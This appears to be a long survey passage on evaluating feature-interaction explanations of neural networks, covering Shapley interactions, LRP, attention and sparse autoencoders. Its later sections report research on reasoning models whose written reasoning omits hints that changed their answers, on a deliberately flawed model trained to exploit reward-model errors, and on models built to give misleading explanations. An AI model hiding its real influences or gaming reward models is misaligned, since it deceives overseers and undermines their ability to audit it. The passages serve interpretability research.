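Pair scores don't produce a single order, so Baniecki and colleagues search for two sets of each size, one with the highest predicted score and one with the lowest. They run the model on both and add up the differences. For "not really bad", the Faith-Shap scores of order two select these sets:

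| Words kept | Highest prediction (true score) | Lowest prediction (true score) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | really (0) | bad (−4) | 4 |
| 2 | not, bad (3) | really, bad (−6) | 9 |

The total is 13. The Shapley values rank "not" first and tie the other two words, and breaking the tie either way gives a total of 8. No ranking could give 13, because the best single word, "really", is not in the best pair.

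On 1,000 image-caption pairs from MS COCO, FIxLIP had a larger area than the first-order methods and Integrated Jacobians. Fitting it to lightly masked inputs improved its results when less than half of the input was missing, and fitting it to heavily masked inputs improved them when more was missing. Its results were worse for images with more patches, possibly in part because the search has to be greedy when there are many units. An explanation can also fail the test by leaving out the effects of single units, even if all its interactions are correct.

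Mehrotra and colleagues rejected insertion and deletion for H-Sets because the altered images differ too much from the training data, and rejected remove-and-retrain because it takes too much computation. They used ROAD instead, but its scores barely depend on the size of the sets. For one network, sets of up to 250 features scored 0.42, while sets of up to 2,000 and up to 5,000 both scored 0.37. ROAD therefore can't be used to determine which pixels belong in the same set.

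Removal tests generally show that the selected units matter, but not that they interact. A direct test would compute the house-price subtraction for a reported pair in new random contexts and compare the average with the reported value.

### The pointing game for pairs

The original pointing game checks whether a heat map highlights the right object. The version for pairs uses grids of four photographs and measures how much of the interaction between words and patches has the right sign. Baniecki and colleagues averaged this measure over 500 ImageNet grids for a CLIP model. Grad-ECLIP is a first-order heat map made for CLIP.

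| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, 70% of units kept | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley weights | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

First-order methods can hardly pass this test because a heat map gives each patch one score for the whole caption. If it highlights four objects equally, each highlight is right for only one of the four object words. This predicts results of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for two, three and four objects, and Grad-ECLIP's results are close to these values.

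The paper gives 0.25 as the score of a random explanation. That is too low for interaction methods, because interactions with random signs would be right about half the time. The right baseline for the score of 0.85 is therefore 0.5. The test also assumes that CLIP can tell the objects apart. If it can't, even a correct explanation would score badly.

### Agreement with human annotations

HotpotQA comes with labels for the sentences a reader needs to answer each question. Kang and colleagues measured how well an explanation's *r* strongest interactions match them:

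$$\text{Recovery@}r=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{|S^*\cap S_i|}{|S_i|}$$

Here $S^*$ is the set of labelled sentences and $S_i$ is the *i*-th strongest interaction. With *r* = 10, SPEX recovered more than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every number of training masks. In one passage of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest third-order interaction contained exactly the three labelled sentences.

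The formula gives a single labelled sentence the maximum score, so a high value doesn't show that an explanation joined the right sentences. Also, if a question has two labelled sentences, only three sets contain nothing else, so the value at *r* = 10 can't exceed 0.77.

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations made of single tokens, token pairs and span pairs on two tasks. In SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it does the same for a claim and its evidence. Each pair contains one token or span from each text. An algorithm groups tokens that interact strongly, and neighbouring tokens within a group form a span. All three types of explanation used the same number of tokens. The two datasets, two models and three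 ways of computing scores gave 12 comparisons.

Masking the top tokens from single-token explanations changed the model's label most often in seven comparisons, and masking those from token-pair explanations did so in five. When the model saw only the top tokens, span-pair explanations did best in seven comparisons. Span-pair explanations also agreed better with people. The table shows average precision for BERT, in per cent.

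| Explanation | Unit of comparison | Shapley | Attention | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, single tokens | tokens | 75.5 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| SNLI, span pairs | tokens | 75.6 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| SNLI, span pairs | pairs | 30.2 | 57.4 | 39.4 | 33.8 |
| FEVER, single tokens | tokens | 58.1 | 56.9 | 61.1 | 63.1 |
| FEVER, span pairs | tokens | 67.0 | 68.7 | 72.2 | 67.5 |
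| FEVER, span pairs | pairs | 19.9 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 19.3 |

Random span pairs score 77.0%, presumably because people had marked a large share of these short texts, so a score of 78.3% is only slightly better than random. Matching whole pairs is a harder and more informative test. By that measure, attention-based spans on SNLI beat random ones by 24 points, while Shapley-based spans did worse than random. Yet Shapley-based explanations were among the best at finding tokens whose removal changes the label. Sun and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the two properties.

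An explanation's agreement with human annotations isn't evidence that it is faithful to the model, because the annotators never looked at the model. They marked what a person would need, so an explanation that reproduced their markings without using the model would score perfectly. Suppose a classifier has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "not". An explanation that correctly highlighted "not" would score worse than one that wrongly highlighted the conflicting phrases. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures.

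Human labels can also measure something different from interaction. In Tsang and colleagues' test on film reviews, the Shapley interaction index had a correlation of −0.02 with people's ratings of phrases, compared with 0.84 for ArchAttribute. The ratings measure how positive a phrase is, while the index measures what its words add beyond their separate effects. For "bad" and "awful", the two measures have opposite signs, so the low correlation doesn't mean the index was wrong about BERT.

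### Sanity checks

An explanation of a model should change when the model changes. Janizek and colleagues compared the interactions in a trained network with those in two other networks, one with random weights and one trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlation was 0 in both comparisons. This check would detect a method that mostly reflected the input, but a method that returned random numbers would also pass, so a second check has to show that the results are repeatable.

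Mehrotra and colleagues ran H-Sets five times. The standard deviation of its ROAD score was at most 0.02, but rose to as much as 0.05 when the search started from random pixels in each segment. Two runs can score equally well and highlight different regions, so counting how many of the strongest interactions recur across runs would better measure how stable the explanations are.

Tsang and colleagues compared the interactions themselves by averaging each feature pair's interaction strength over an increasing number of contexts and checking how many of the top pairs stayed the same. Few did when they went from one context to the two that ArchDetect uses, and many more did when they added a third. They take this as support for stopping at two. But a third context makes up only a third of the average, so some of this stability is automatic.

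Changing the baseline is just as important because the replacement for a removed unit can multiply an interaction or create a false one. Recomputing the explanation with a second replacement shows which interactions keep their sign. Integrated Hessians can also be checked by adding up the entries, whose sum should equal the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline. Janizek and colleagues usually needed fewer than 300 sample points for this to hold approximately.

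None of these checks protects against a model designed to produce misleading explanations. Researchers have built such models for LIME and SHAP, and Janizek and colleagues expect their own method to be vulnerable too. They give the example of a lender hiding its model's use of race or gender, and suggest having impartial auditors produce the explanations.

### Whether interactions help people

*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether users could predict a model's output from explanations alone. One group saw how important each part of the image, text or other input was. A second group also saw interactions between kinds of input, computed from second derivatives. Another group saw every stage of the tool, including examples that activate the same internal features. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with standard deviations for the first two groups.

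| Task | Importance only | With interactions | Full tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 55.0 ± 0.0 | 65.0 ± 5.0 | 81.7 |
| Film genres | 50.0 ± 13.2 | 53.7 ± 7.6 | 65.0 |
| Sentiment in videos | 71.7 ± 17.6 | 76.7 ± 10.4 | 100.0 |

Accuracy was 10, 3.7 and 5 points higher with interactions, but each group had only three people. The number of users is given as 21 in seven groups in the paper's text, but as 15 in the table's caption. For film genres and videos, the gain is smaller than the variation between users. The second group also saw more information, so the gain may not come from the interactions themselves. Baniecki and colleagues cite this study as showing that pairwise interactions are necessary for understanding complex multimodal models, but the groups were too small to establish that.

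*Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) chose words whose effect on a sentiment classifier surprises people. Without explanations, participants judged the words' sentiment correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing. All but one of the explanation interfaces helped them recognise that the model should treat these words as strong evidence, and combinations of two tools worked best. The tools showed examples, patterns and distributions rather than interaction scores, so the study doesn't show that an interaction index would help.

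In *CafGa* (2025), ten participants, four of them novices, grouped the words of a text to create explanations. Experts then chose the most helpful explanation from each set of three, one made by a participant and two by automatic methods. This design measures preference, and people may prefer an explanation that misleads them.

Sun and colleagues tested explanations on a network instead of people. They trained it to imitate the original model's labels, with the explanation marked in its input. Marking span pairs helped most in nine of 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 points of F1, a measure of accuracy. However, the network also received the marks during the test, and their positions might reveal the label to a network without helping a person.

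The evidence that interactions help with debugging consists mainly of single cases, such as the trolley prompt that Kang and colleagues examined. A more convincing study would give dozens of people the same amount of information, with and without interactions, and ask them to predict a model's errors on new inputs.

### A checklist for published explanations

- Does the paper state the input units, the replacement for removed units, the output score and the interaction index?
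- Do the main interactions keep their sign with a different replacement?
- How well does the explanation predict the model's scores on new masks, on the intact input, and on inputs with only one or two units missing?
- Does the comparison include a random explanation and masks that none of the methods used for fitting?
- Has anyone recomputed the highlighted interactions directly in new contexts?
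- Do the same interactions return with a different random seed, and disappear when the model's weights are random?
- Does the paper use agreement with human annotations as evidence about the model?
- If the paper says that the explanation helps people, how many took part, what did they have to do, and what did the comparison group see?
- Can someone other than the model's owner repeat the analysis?

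## Heat maps, attention weights and the model's own explanations as alternatives

Most people who want to know why a network labelled a photograph or wrote a sentence look at a heat map, inspect the network's attention weights or ask the model, rather than compute interactions. A heat map colours each patch or word by its first-order attribution. These methods often need only one or two passes through the network, and they are enough for some questions.

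### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the standard heat map for convolutional networks. It uses the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the picture to a coarse grid (7 by 7 in ResNet-50) with many channels, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM differentiates the logit of a class with respect to every value in a channel and averages these slopes over the grid, which gives the channel a weight $\alpha_k$. The heat at grid position *u* is

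$$L(u)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u)\Big)$$

where $A_k(u)$ is the activation of channel *k* at that position. With two channels of weight 0.5 and −1, a position with activations 4 and 1 gets a heat of 1. A position with activations 0 and 2 comes to −2, which the formula turns into 0, so evidence against the class disappears from the map.

Computing the heat map takes one forward pass and a backward pass through the last few layers. The map shows roughly where the evidence for a class lies, which can be enough to raise the suspicion that an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark. However, a network that needs ears and eyes together can produce the same two warm spots as a network that counts them separately.

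### Relevance propagation and AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. At a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_iW_{ij}}{\sum_k x_kW_{kj}}\,R_j$$

If a neuron with relevance 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get 6 and 2. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

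This rule doesn't fit some steps in transformers, so Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived others for them in *AttnLRP*. Activation functions and normalisation layers pass relevance back unchanged. When two factors are multiplied, such as an attention weight and the content it lets through, each receives half the relevance. This equal split hides the interaction between them, in the same way as the Shapley value does. The researchers approximate the softmax, which turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1, with a linear function whose constant term absorbs part of the relevance.

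With a common memory-saving technique, AttnLRP takes two forward passes and one backward pass however long the input is, while removing tokens one at a time from a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 forward passes. Achtibat and colleagues measured an explanation's accuracy by the area between two curves, one removing the least relevant tokens or patches first and the other removing the most relevant first. A larger area means a more accurate explanation.

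| Method | Photographs, vision transformer | Film reviews, LLaMA 2 | Next word on Wikipedia, LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | | |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

CP-LRP is an earlier variant that treats attention weights as constants. Its score on photographs rose from 2.53 to 6.06 when Achtibat and colleagues gave it AttnLRP's noise-reducing rule for linear layers. AttnLRP's new attention rules therefore account for very little of its gain on images.

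*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the halving rule makes scores depend on how a programmer arranges the calculation. For example, the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ is 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4.

| Order of multiplication | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*x*₁*x*₂)*x*₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| *x*₁(*x*₂*x*₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The Shapley values are 8 each in both cases. In a small attention network that classifies digits, changing the order of multiplication left the outputs the same, but the AttnLRP scores from the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79.

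They also compared heat maps for BERT with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the logit changes when one token is removed. On single sentences from film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Low agreement with leave-one-out is weak evidence against AttnLRP, though it seems to contradict the table above. Leave-one-out tests each token with all the others in place, so if a review contains both "bad" and "awful", removing either may change little, and both score low. When You and colleagues removed many tokens in order of importance, leave-one-out also did slightly worse than both LRP variants on the sentences and much worse on the full reviews.

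According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing versions of LRP for transformers also ignore the signals that encode each token's position, so the relevance that reaches the input no longer adds up to the output.

### ViT Shapley: a second network that outputs the explanation

KernelSHAP needs more than 100,000 model calls before its Shapley value estimates for 196 patches converge. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, moved this computation into training. Their method, ViT Shapley, trains a second vision transformer, the explainer, to score every patch of an image for every class in one forward pass.

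Nobody has to compute a correct Shapley value to train it. The explainer learns to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

over images, classes and random masks *S*, with its scores $\phi_i$ forced to add up to the difference between the full and the empty mask. This is the best-fit property that KernelSHAP uses for one image at a time. Covert and colleagues prove that the explainer's average error is at most $\sqrt{2H(\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*)}$, where $\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*$ is the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest possible one and *H* is about 5.9 for 196 patches. Measured against accurate values, the explainer did as well as KernelSHAP with roughly 120,000 model calls.

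To handle missing patches, they first fine-tuned the classifier to keep its predictions on partial images close to the original predictions on whole images. The Shapley values describe this fine-tuned classifier. The next table gives the average probability of the correct class as patches are removed from most to least important, so lower is better.

| Method | Photographs | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
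| Random order | 0.951 | 0.847 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | 0.937 | 0.681 |
| LRP, earlier transformer version | 0.779 | 0.551 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.307 |

The explainer was trained on this classifier's responses to masked images, which gives it an advantage when the test measures those same responses. But it also did best when a separately trained network scored the masked images. Its lead was even clearer for classes other than the correct one, where most heat maps barely change from class to class. Grad-CAM's poor result on photographs applies only to vision transformers and is weak evidence of how it performs on convolutional networks. The comparison also predates AttnLRP.

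Each classifier needs its own explainer, so the method is worth using when someone has to explain the same classifier's predictions on thousands of images. The output is still a list of Shapley values, and the Shapley value of "bad" in "not really bad" was 0.

### What the impossibility results rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that two common inferences are unsafe for any method that is complete and linear: that a positive score means increasing the feature would raise the output, and that a score of zero means changing it would do nothing. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature gets the score it would get if it were the only one. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

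One feature is enough to see why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare two models:

| Feature value | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 |

Completeness requires the score to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both models, but slightly raising the feature increases model A's output and decreases model B's. Interaction scores can't distinguish the two models either, because a single feature has nothing to interact with.

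The general theorem covers any pair of behaviours near the input. It assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood and that the class of models is flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside it, as neural networks are. Then a user who sees only the attribution can't be sure of telling the two behaviours apart better than by tossing a coin. This is a worst-case result, but the problem is not confined to contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for the simple family *ax*ⁿ − *x* with random *a*, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time under a suitable baseline.

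They also trained networks on five tables and three sets of small images, then tested whether each method could predict if changing a feature by up to 10% of its range would raise the output, or change it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests used single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about patches or superpixels.

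The theorem does not rule out reliable answers in every case. Every method tested is right about a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, one can run the model on altered inputs. If a watermark covers ten pixels and the model's output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a dependence on the watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The theorem also concerns changes in a feature's value, while R² measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of removing features.

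When two inputs carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels do, equally accurate models can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of features can then order every pair, match each model and stay the same across models. This matters most to people who retrain a model and expect its heat maps not to change.

Even a heat map that describes the model correctly can mislead readers about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label but help the model cancel noise. Suppose a classifier measures the brightness of an object and subtracts the brightness of the background to correct for the lighting. Gradients, LRP, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients then give the background a nonzero score, even though it contains no evidence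 about the object. An interaction method would not reveal the problem, because subtraction is additive and so involves no interaction between the two features.

### Attribution for generated text

A classifier has one output to explain, whereas a language model generates a series of tokens, each of which becomes input for the next. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores for such a model have no definite meaning until someone specifies five things: the score, what stays fixed, which output needs explaining, how the model generates it, and which inputs can receive credit.

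Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If an explanation of "noir" can credit any earlier token, much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If it can credit only the prompt, "black" gets the most. Both explanations are correct, but a user who sees the first and concludes that the prompt hardly mattered commits what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Someone tracing an invented fact in a summary could make the same mistake and overlook the passage in the source document that prompted it.

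Nguyen measured the effect with Integrated Gradients on 120 factual questions and a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the marker that begins the text. Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, replacing about half of the top five. Switching the score from the logit to the log-probability had a similar effect, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between the two rankings.

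Holding the earlier tokens fixed hides influence that passed through generated words, which is the problem VTRACE addresses. The model writes "noir" rather than "noire" because "chien" is masculine, and it wrote "chien" because the prompt contained "dog". With "chien" fixed, "dog" gets no credit. Scoring the whole sentence at once recovers this influence. For "noir" alone, "black" supplies the colour and "chien" the gender, and only an interaction score would separate this joint effect from their individual effects.

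The model's design can also affect the accuracy of Integrated Gradients. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and that choice can change abruptly as the method moves from the baseline to the input. With 200 steps, the scores missed the true change in output by a median of 47%. Freezing the choice of subnetworks reduced this to 17%. The unfrozen scores still ranked tokens better than chance for 91% of the targets in a deletion test, so they can be used to find important tokens even when the sizes of the scores are unreliable.

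### Attention weights are not interactions

At each layer of a transformer, every attention head computes a table of weights that show how much each token draws on every other. The table has one entry per pair of tokens and requires no computation beyond the forward pass, so people may want to read it as a table of interactions.

Two small examples show why attention weights don't reliably measure interactions. In the first, the output position attends to two words with a weight of 0.5 each, and the words have values 3 and 1, so the output is 2. If removing a word sets its value to zero and leaves the weights unchanged, the interaction is 2 − 1.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. The model is additive even though the weights are large. In the second, the output position attends to "not" through one head and "bad" through another, and a later layer multiplies the two heads' outputs. The two words then interact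 strongly, though neither attends to the other.

The published debate was about a simpler reading, which treats one attention weight per word as a heat map. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers with an attention layer on top of a recurrent network. The weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. For many inputs, they could also find very different weights that barely changed the prediction. They concluded that the original weights could not be *the* reason for the prediction.

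Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so swapping the attention weights for one input while freezing everything else proves little. They trained complete alternative models instead. On some datasets, a model with equal weights for all words was about as accurate, so attention could explain little there. On others, the learned weights guided a simpler classifier better than the alternatives did. Attention is therefore possible evidence that has to be tested for each model and task. Neither paper tested whether the weights represent interactions, so the exchange doesn't support reading them that way.

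Attention rollout tries to repair the heat map by following attention through all the layers. It multiplies the tables together:

$$\tilde A^{(l)}=A^{(l)}\,\tilde A^{(l-1)}$$

If the output position gives a token a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, and that token gives another a weight of 0.4 in the first, this path contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Rollout still ignores the information the tokens carry and what the other layers do with it, and it produces the same map for every class. In Achtibat and colleagues' removal test, it scored 1.31 on photographs, well above chance, but −0.64 on film reviews and −3.49 on Wikipedia text, both worse than a random order.

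Using the gradient helps a great deal. A version of rollout that multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and keeps only positive contributions, scored 2.60, 1.61 and 9.79 on the same three tests, not far behind AttnLRP on text. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) proposed attention attribution, which applies Integrated Gradients to the attention weights by scaling them up from zero and gives each connection between two tokens a signed score.

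These scores measure how much a connection contributed, which is different from an interaction. In the additive example above, the two connections would score 1.5 and 0.5 even though the words don't interact. The attention weights are enough for someone who only wants to know which positions a head reads from.

### Asking the model

A language model can explain its answer in words, either when asked afterwards or in the reasoning it writes beforehand. Words can express what a heat map can't, such as "the first word reverses the second", or knowledge that isn't in the prompt. Heat maps can also be hard to use. In Eidt and Feldhus (2026), *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, 18 computer science students rated an interpretability tool, and the attribution heat map had the lowest median rating for ease of use, 3 out of 5.

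The risk that Sun describes, of a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, is greatest when a model explains its own answer, because the explanation is more text from the same model. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, since the model takes that text as input, whereas an explanation written afterwards can't. Even when the reasoning comes first, the model may also use information that the reasoning leaves out.

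Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. When a hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was usually longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

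*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ordinary questions without hints. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", with a plausible argument each time, it can't have reached both answers by the reasoning it gives. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

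The two sets of figures are far apart because the tests detect different failures. Contradictions reveal only biases strong enough to flip an answer, so a model with a low rate may still leave many smaller influences out of its explanations. Hint tests measure omissions directly, but only for causes the researchers chose, and an explanation that omits a hint can still be accurate in other respects. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may have different rates.

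A second model can also write the explanation. In Eidt and Feldhus's tool, a vision-language model describes the heat map, and an automatic check confirmed 87% to 92% of its statements about attributions. That check compares the description with the heat map, so it doesn't detect errors that the description repeats from the heat map.

Masking can test a claim about a few words with only a few model calls. If a model's explanation for reading "not really bad" as praise is that "not" reverses "bad", four calls are enough to compute the interaction between those two words with "really" in place. In the worked example the interaction is 11, which supports the explanation. A value near zero would count against the explanation, even if it sounded convincing.

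## Concepts, internal features and circuits as alternatives

An interaction of 11 between "not" and "bad" measures how much the score depends on having both words. It doesn't show where the network combines the two words or what it computes from them. To learn that, researchers study the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Some tools search the activations for a concept chosen in advance. Others identify the network's internal parts and trace how one affects the next.

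### Concepts in image models

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. One of their questions was whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a few dozen pictures of the concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction pointing to the striped side is the concept activation vector *v*.
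4. For each zebra photograph, compute the slope of the "zebra" logit *f* along that direction, $\nabla_h f(h)\cdot v$, where *h* is the photograph's activation.

The concept's score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive slope. If 34 of 40 have one, "stripes" scores 0.85. Because the score ignores the size of each slope, a concept that raises the logit for every photograph by a tiny amount scores 1.

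Step 3 almost always succeeds, even for a meaningless concept. A layer may have 100,000 values per picture, and in so many dimensions a linear classifier can separate any 50 pictures from any 50 others. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times against different random pictures, and reject the concept if its scores don't differ consistently from 0.5. This test can't detect badly chosen examples. If most of the striped pictures show fabric, the vector may represent fabric rather than stripes.

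Automatic concept discovery doesn't require a list of concepts. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues proposed a method that cuts photographs of one class into superpixels of several sizes, enlarges each piece to the network's input size, and groups the pieces by their activations. The method treats each group as a concept and scores it as above. For basketball photographs, the players' jerseys ranked higher than the ball.

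An enlarged jersey on a plain background is as unlike the network's training images as a photograph with black patches. Some groups have no clear meaning, and a person has to name the rest. Since every concept is a piece of a picture, the method can't find concepts that depend on how several pieces are arranged.

Both methods score one concept at a time, so they don't show whether a model's zebra prediction depends on stripes and a horse's shape together. One could test this with the house-price subtraction by removing one concept's direction from the activation, then the other's, then both, but neither method includes that step.

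### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from a model's activations. Its accuracy at different layers can show where a network combines two words. Suppose an early layer has one signal for whether "not" is present and another for whether the adjective is "good" or "bad". "Good" and "not bad" are praise, while "bad" and "not good" are criticism. No weighted sum of the two signals separates praise from criticism in all four cases, so a linear probe fails at that layer. If a probe succeeds a few layers later, the layers in between have combined the two words.

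A probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Information can be present in a layer without affecting the output, and a powerful probe may combine the features itself.

Probes also require labelled examples of the property, so they can't reveal anything that nobody thought to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds properties without labels. It rewrites an activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

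$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=\sum_k f_k\,d_k+b$$

Here $f_k$ is the strength of feature *k* and $d_k$ its direction. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so most of them stay at zero on any one input. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

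The autoencoder's penalty on total feature strength affects what counts as one feature. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together reproduce the activation with strengths of 3 and 4, which total 7. The third reproduces it alone with a strength of 5. If two properties often occur together, training therefore favours a separate feature for the combination. For a network that represents "not" and "bad" separately, the autoencoder could learn a "not bad" feature, so the list of features depends partly on the autoencoder.

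In a language model, a feature typically responds to a topic, a grammatical role or a fact. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. Setting the feature to ten times its highest normal value made the model describe itself as the bridge. Not every feature has such an effect. According to a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will change the model's behaviour.

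Goh and colleagues reported in 2021 that a single neuron in CLIP's image encoder responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Researchers can label the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's image embeddings by comparing each feature's direction with the text embeddings of candidate words.

Comparing a feature's direction with the caption's embedding also shows how much the feature affects the score. Before the embeddings are scaled to length 1, a feature of strength 3 whose direction has a dot product of 0.1 with the caption's embedding adds 0.3 to the score. Apart from the scaling, the features of the final embedding therefore contribute additively. Any interaction between patches, such as those of the dog and the ball, has already happened in earlier layers.

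People can't label millions of features by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a pipeline that uses a language model to explain each feature, then scores the explanations with tests. Each explanation is a hypothesis based on examples, and the feature may also respond to inputs that the examples didn't include.

### Evidence on the usefulness of sparse autoencoders

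In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts, especially prompts unlike the training examples. The team then gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. The same year, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues similarly found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that probes built on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes across 113 datasets. Both comparisons used properties that have labels, for which sparse autoencoders are least needed.

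*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent had to discover why a deliberately flawed version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit known errors in the reward models that score answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Access to a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help the agent. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model.

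That autoencoder was trained on general text. In earlier work on the same model, agents succeeded with an autoencoder whose training data included the documents from which the model had learned about the errors. A sparse autoencoder can therefore miss a concept that is rare in its own training data, even if the model represents that concept.

### Activation patching and attribution graphs

Features and probes describe one layer at a time. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads or features, and the connections through which they produce a behaviour.

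The basic test is activation patching, which runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and answers "Sacramento" when Oakland replaces Dallas. The researcher copies one component's activation from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the component carries information about the place. Patching inserts a realistic activation, whereas setting the activation to zero can put the network in a state it never reaches by itself.

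*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas prompt. The method replaces parts of the network with sparse features, trained much like those of an autoencoder. It then holds the attention weights fixed and calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. Both groups contribute to features that promote "Austin".

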